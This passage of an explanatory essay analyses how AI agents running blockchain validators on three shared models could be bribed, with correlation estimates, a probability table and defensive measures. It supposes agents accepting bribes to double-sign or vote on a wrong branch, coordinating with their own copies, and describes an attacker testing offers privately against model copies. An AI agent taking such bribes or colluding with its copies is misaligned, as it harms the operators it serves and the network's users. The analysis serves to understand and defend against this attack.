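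These are mistakes about facts and reasoning, and they may come from hard questions or shared training data. Whether an agent takes a bribe also depends on how its developer trained it to behave and what its operator tells it, so agents' decisions about bribes could be more or less correlated than their mistakes.

### One hundred validators, three models

Suppose 100 validators have equal stakes and each has its own AI agent. Forty agents use model A, 35 use model B and 25 use model C. If their decisions were as closely related as the errors that Fortuna and Bertalanič measured, the average correlation over all pairs of agents would be about 0.70. Kohli's formula for the equivalent number of independent votes then gives

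100 / (1 + 99 × 0.70) ≈ 1.4.

If copies of the same model always agreed but the three models were unrelated, the network would make the equivalent of 2.9 independent decisions. If operators' private instructions halved the correlations in the first estimate, the number would be 2.8. All of these estimates are between one and three, rather than 100.

The briber still has to pay every validator whose vote it uses, so a majority costs 51 bribes however the agents decide. What changes is the chance that enough of them accept. Suppose each agent has a 40% chance of accepting a given offer. The table compares 100 independent agents with three unrelated models whose copies all decide alike:

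| Votes the briber needs | 100 independent agents | Three models |
|---|---|---|
| 34, to stop finality | 91% | 64% |
| 51, to outvote the rest | 2% | 35% |
| 67, to finalize a branch | less than one in a million | 16% |

Similarity between agents hurts the briber in the first row, where independent agents would almost certainly supply enough votes. It helps in the other two rows, where the briber needs more votes than the average offer would attract. The briber needs both A and B to finalize a branch. If their decisions were correlated as strongly as the errors of Kohli's judges, the chance of getting both would rise from 16% to 25%.

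A careful briber can improve these odds by running its own copies of the models and testing thousands of offers in private. To get a majority, it then needs the bribes and offers that work on any two of the three models. Finding those offers would cost about the same with 10,000 validators. The briber could also pay someone at the company that supplies model A, much as it could bribe the maintainer of a popular client.

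Similarity might also make the bribes more expensive. A validator that votes twice alone loses only about 0.06 ETH, but if all 40 copies of A do so, the correlation penalty takes 32 ETH from each. An agent that expects its copies to decide as it does should therefore ask for about 32 ETH. The same reasoning applies to votes that cannot be slashed, because the agent would see that its choice probably decides the outcome. In the earlier example of a $10 billion attack, its expected loss would rise from less than $13 to as much as $10,000. It is not known whether current models would reason this way about a bribe.

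Operators can limit the damage by keeping the signing key in fixed software that won't sign conflicting votes, whatever the agent requests. This would stop bribes for double-signing but not for a single vote on the wrong branch. Giving each agent different private instructions would make the briber's tests less reliable. The protocol can't require a mix of models, because it receives only signatures, which don't show which model, if any, chose to sign.
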